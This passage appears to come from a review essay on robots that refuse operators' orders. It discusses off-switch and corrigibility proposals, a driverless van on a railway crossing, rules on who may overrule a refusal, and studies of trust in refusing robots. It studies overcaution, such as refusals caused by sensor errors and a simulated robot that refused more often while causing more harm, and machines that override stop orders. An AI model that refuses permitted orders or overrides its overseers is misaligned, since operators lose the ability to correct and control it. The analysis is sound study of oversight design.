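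Letting a robot refuse orders with no override is a risk even if the robot is right in most disagreements. Suppose the robot is wrong about one order in 1,000 and the operator about one in 100, independently of each other. When they disagree, the robot is right about ten times out of eleven, so refusing usually helps. In the other case, the operator can see the robot's error but can't correct it. An operator's mistake also usually affects only one machine, while a faulty software release can make every forklift in a company refuse the same correct order.

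The assumption that the robot can refuse any order is the easiest to change, because engineers can build in a command that the robot must obey regardless of what it calculates is best.

### An order to stop on a railway crossing

The order to stop is the obvious one for a robot to always obey, even if it could refuse others, such as orders to drive into an aisle or cross a road. Carey's proposal for a small, separately verified stop mechanism fits this rule. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reaches a similar result with rewards designed to make a robot keep its off switch working. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi's robot ranks its values in strict order, so it lets people switch it off even when it is sure what they want.

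These proposals aim to make the switch work, but pressing it may still be a mistake. Suppose a driverless van is on a railway crossing, 10 metres from clearing it. Its remote operator sees a cyclist wobbling on the road beyond and orders a stop. The forward-facing camera doesn't show the train approaching from the side. At 5 metres per second, the van would clear the crossing in 2 seconds. If it stops and then accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 4.5 seconds from when it restarts.

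If the train is 20 seconds away when the van stops, the operator has about 15 seconds to understand the danger and release the van. An alarm and a picture of the train would probably be enough. If the train is 6 seconds away, the operator has 1.5 seconds, which is too little for most people.

Letting the van refuse any stop order its software classifies as dangerous would solve this problem but bring back the original objection. A narrower exception would let the van finish crossing the tracks and stop just beyond them, but only at crossings on its map and only if it travels no more than 15 metres.

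| Situation when the operator orders a stop | Van always stops | Van may refuse if its software judges stopping dangerous | Van finishes a mapped crossing, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tracks, train 20 seconds away | Operator has time to release it | Van clears the tracks | Van clears the tracks |
| On the tracks, train 6 seconds away | Train probably hits the van | Van clears the tracks | Van clears the tracks |
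| Ordinary road, child ahead whom the software has missed | Van stops | Van may drive on | Van stops |
| On the tracks, no train, missed child just beyond | Van stops | Van may hit the child | Van may hit the child |

The narrow exception seems the best of the three. It depends on the van's position and a map, which engineers can check in advance, and it limits how far a mistake can carry the van. If the map wrongly shows a crossing on an ordinary street, the van could still travel 15 metres after an order to stop and kill someone. The van should also wait before the tracks until there is room on the far side, which would leave fewer reasons to order a stop on the crossing.

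The original off-switch game does not capture this problem because switching off is always worth 0 and the person knows whether the alternative is better or worse. In Garber and colleagues' version, the value of switching off can depend on the situation, so the game can represent an operator who does not know about the train.

### Who may overrule a refusal

Someone has to decide what happens when a robot refuses an order other than to stop and the person insists. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that the outcome should depend on the robot's reason for refusing.

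| Robot's reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The order would endanger the user | Yes |
| The order would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| The order would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The order would be inefficient | In an emergency |

The robot must always give its reasons, and a user who wants to overrule it must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. A passenger rushing to hospital could therefore force a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn. Slavkovik and colleagues reason that people may accept risks for themselves but that bystanders have had no chance to consent.

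They are less consistent about the guide dog. In their table, a user can overrule a refusal meant to protect that user, but elsewhere they write that people should have no such choice when obeying would cause direct, serious harm, such as a blind person stepping in front of a car. The difference may be whether the person understands the risk, since a blind handler who hasn't heard the car has not accepted the danger of walking in front of it.

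The rule also gives remote operators very little power. They are hardly ever the ones at risk, so almost every safety refusal is classified as protecting other people, and operators cannot overrule those refusals. This applies even if the forklift's scanner mistakes plastic film for a worker. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong, but their rule gives the operator no remedy for this error. A better rule would let the operator overrule the forklift after obtaining evidence that its sensors lack, such as confirmation from someone standing in the aisle.

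Mirsky would leave ultimate control with a robot's designers, who set the thresholds at which it may override people. This helps with errors that engineers can correct in the next software release, but not with a robot that is refusing a correct order now. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a robot's ability to disobey. For example, a thief could stand a cardboard figure in front of a delivery robot so that it refuses its operator's orders to drive away.

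### How people judge robots that refuse

People seem to trust robots more when they refuse dangerous orders, at least in written scenarios. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift an overloaded crate. The robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and suggested a safer alternative. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it suggested an alternative.

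All ten orders were clearly risky, so the robot was right every time it refused. The study doesn't show how people would react to a robot that refused a safe order because its sensors were wrong, or how long they would keep trusting it afterwards. Refusing can also damage trust when the robot has sensible priorities of its own. *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, a separate study with 38 players of a firefighting game, treated a robot teammate's refusal to help immediately as a breach of trust.

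Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse. With the kinds of user it had trained with, a robot trained by a standard method refused about 14 orders per session, and 1.7% of risky orders led to harm. With unfamiliar users and less reliable information, it refused about 28, yet harm rose to 9.9%. A robot can therefore disobey more often and still become less safe. When the researchers removed its ability to ask for clarification or suggest alternatives, harm with familiar users rose from 1.7% to 5%, and its refusals corresponded much less closely to the dangerous orders. The simulated users' trust also fell, but this is weak evidence about real people because a formula based on the scenario ratings produced the result.

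In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), participants wanted to keep a good deal of control, including giving directions even when the robot could find the way by itself, and explanations significantly improved their experience. Explanations would matter even more when the robot refuses a command, because a blind user cannot look to see whether the refusal is justified. If the robot says that a car is coming from the left, the user can listen for it before deciding whether to insist.
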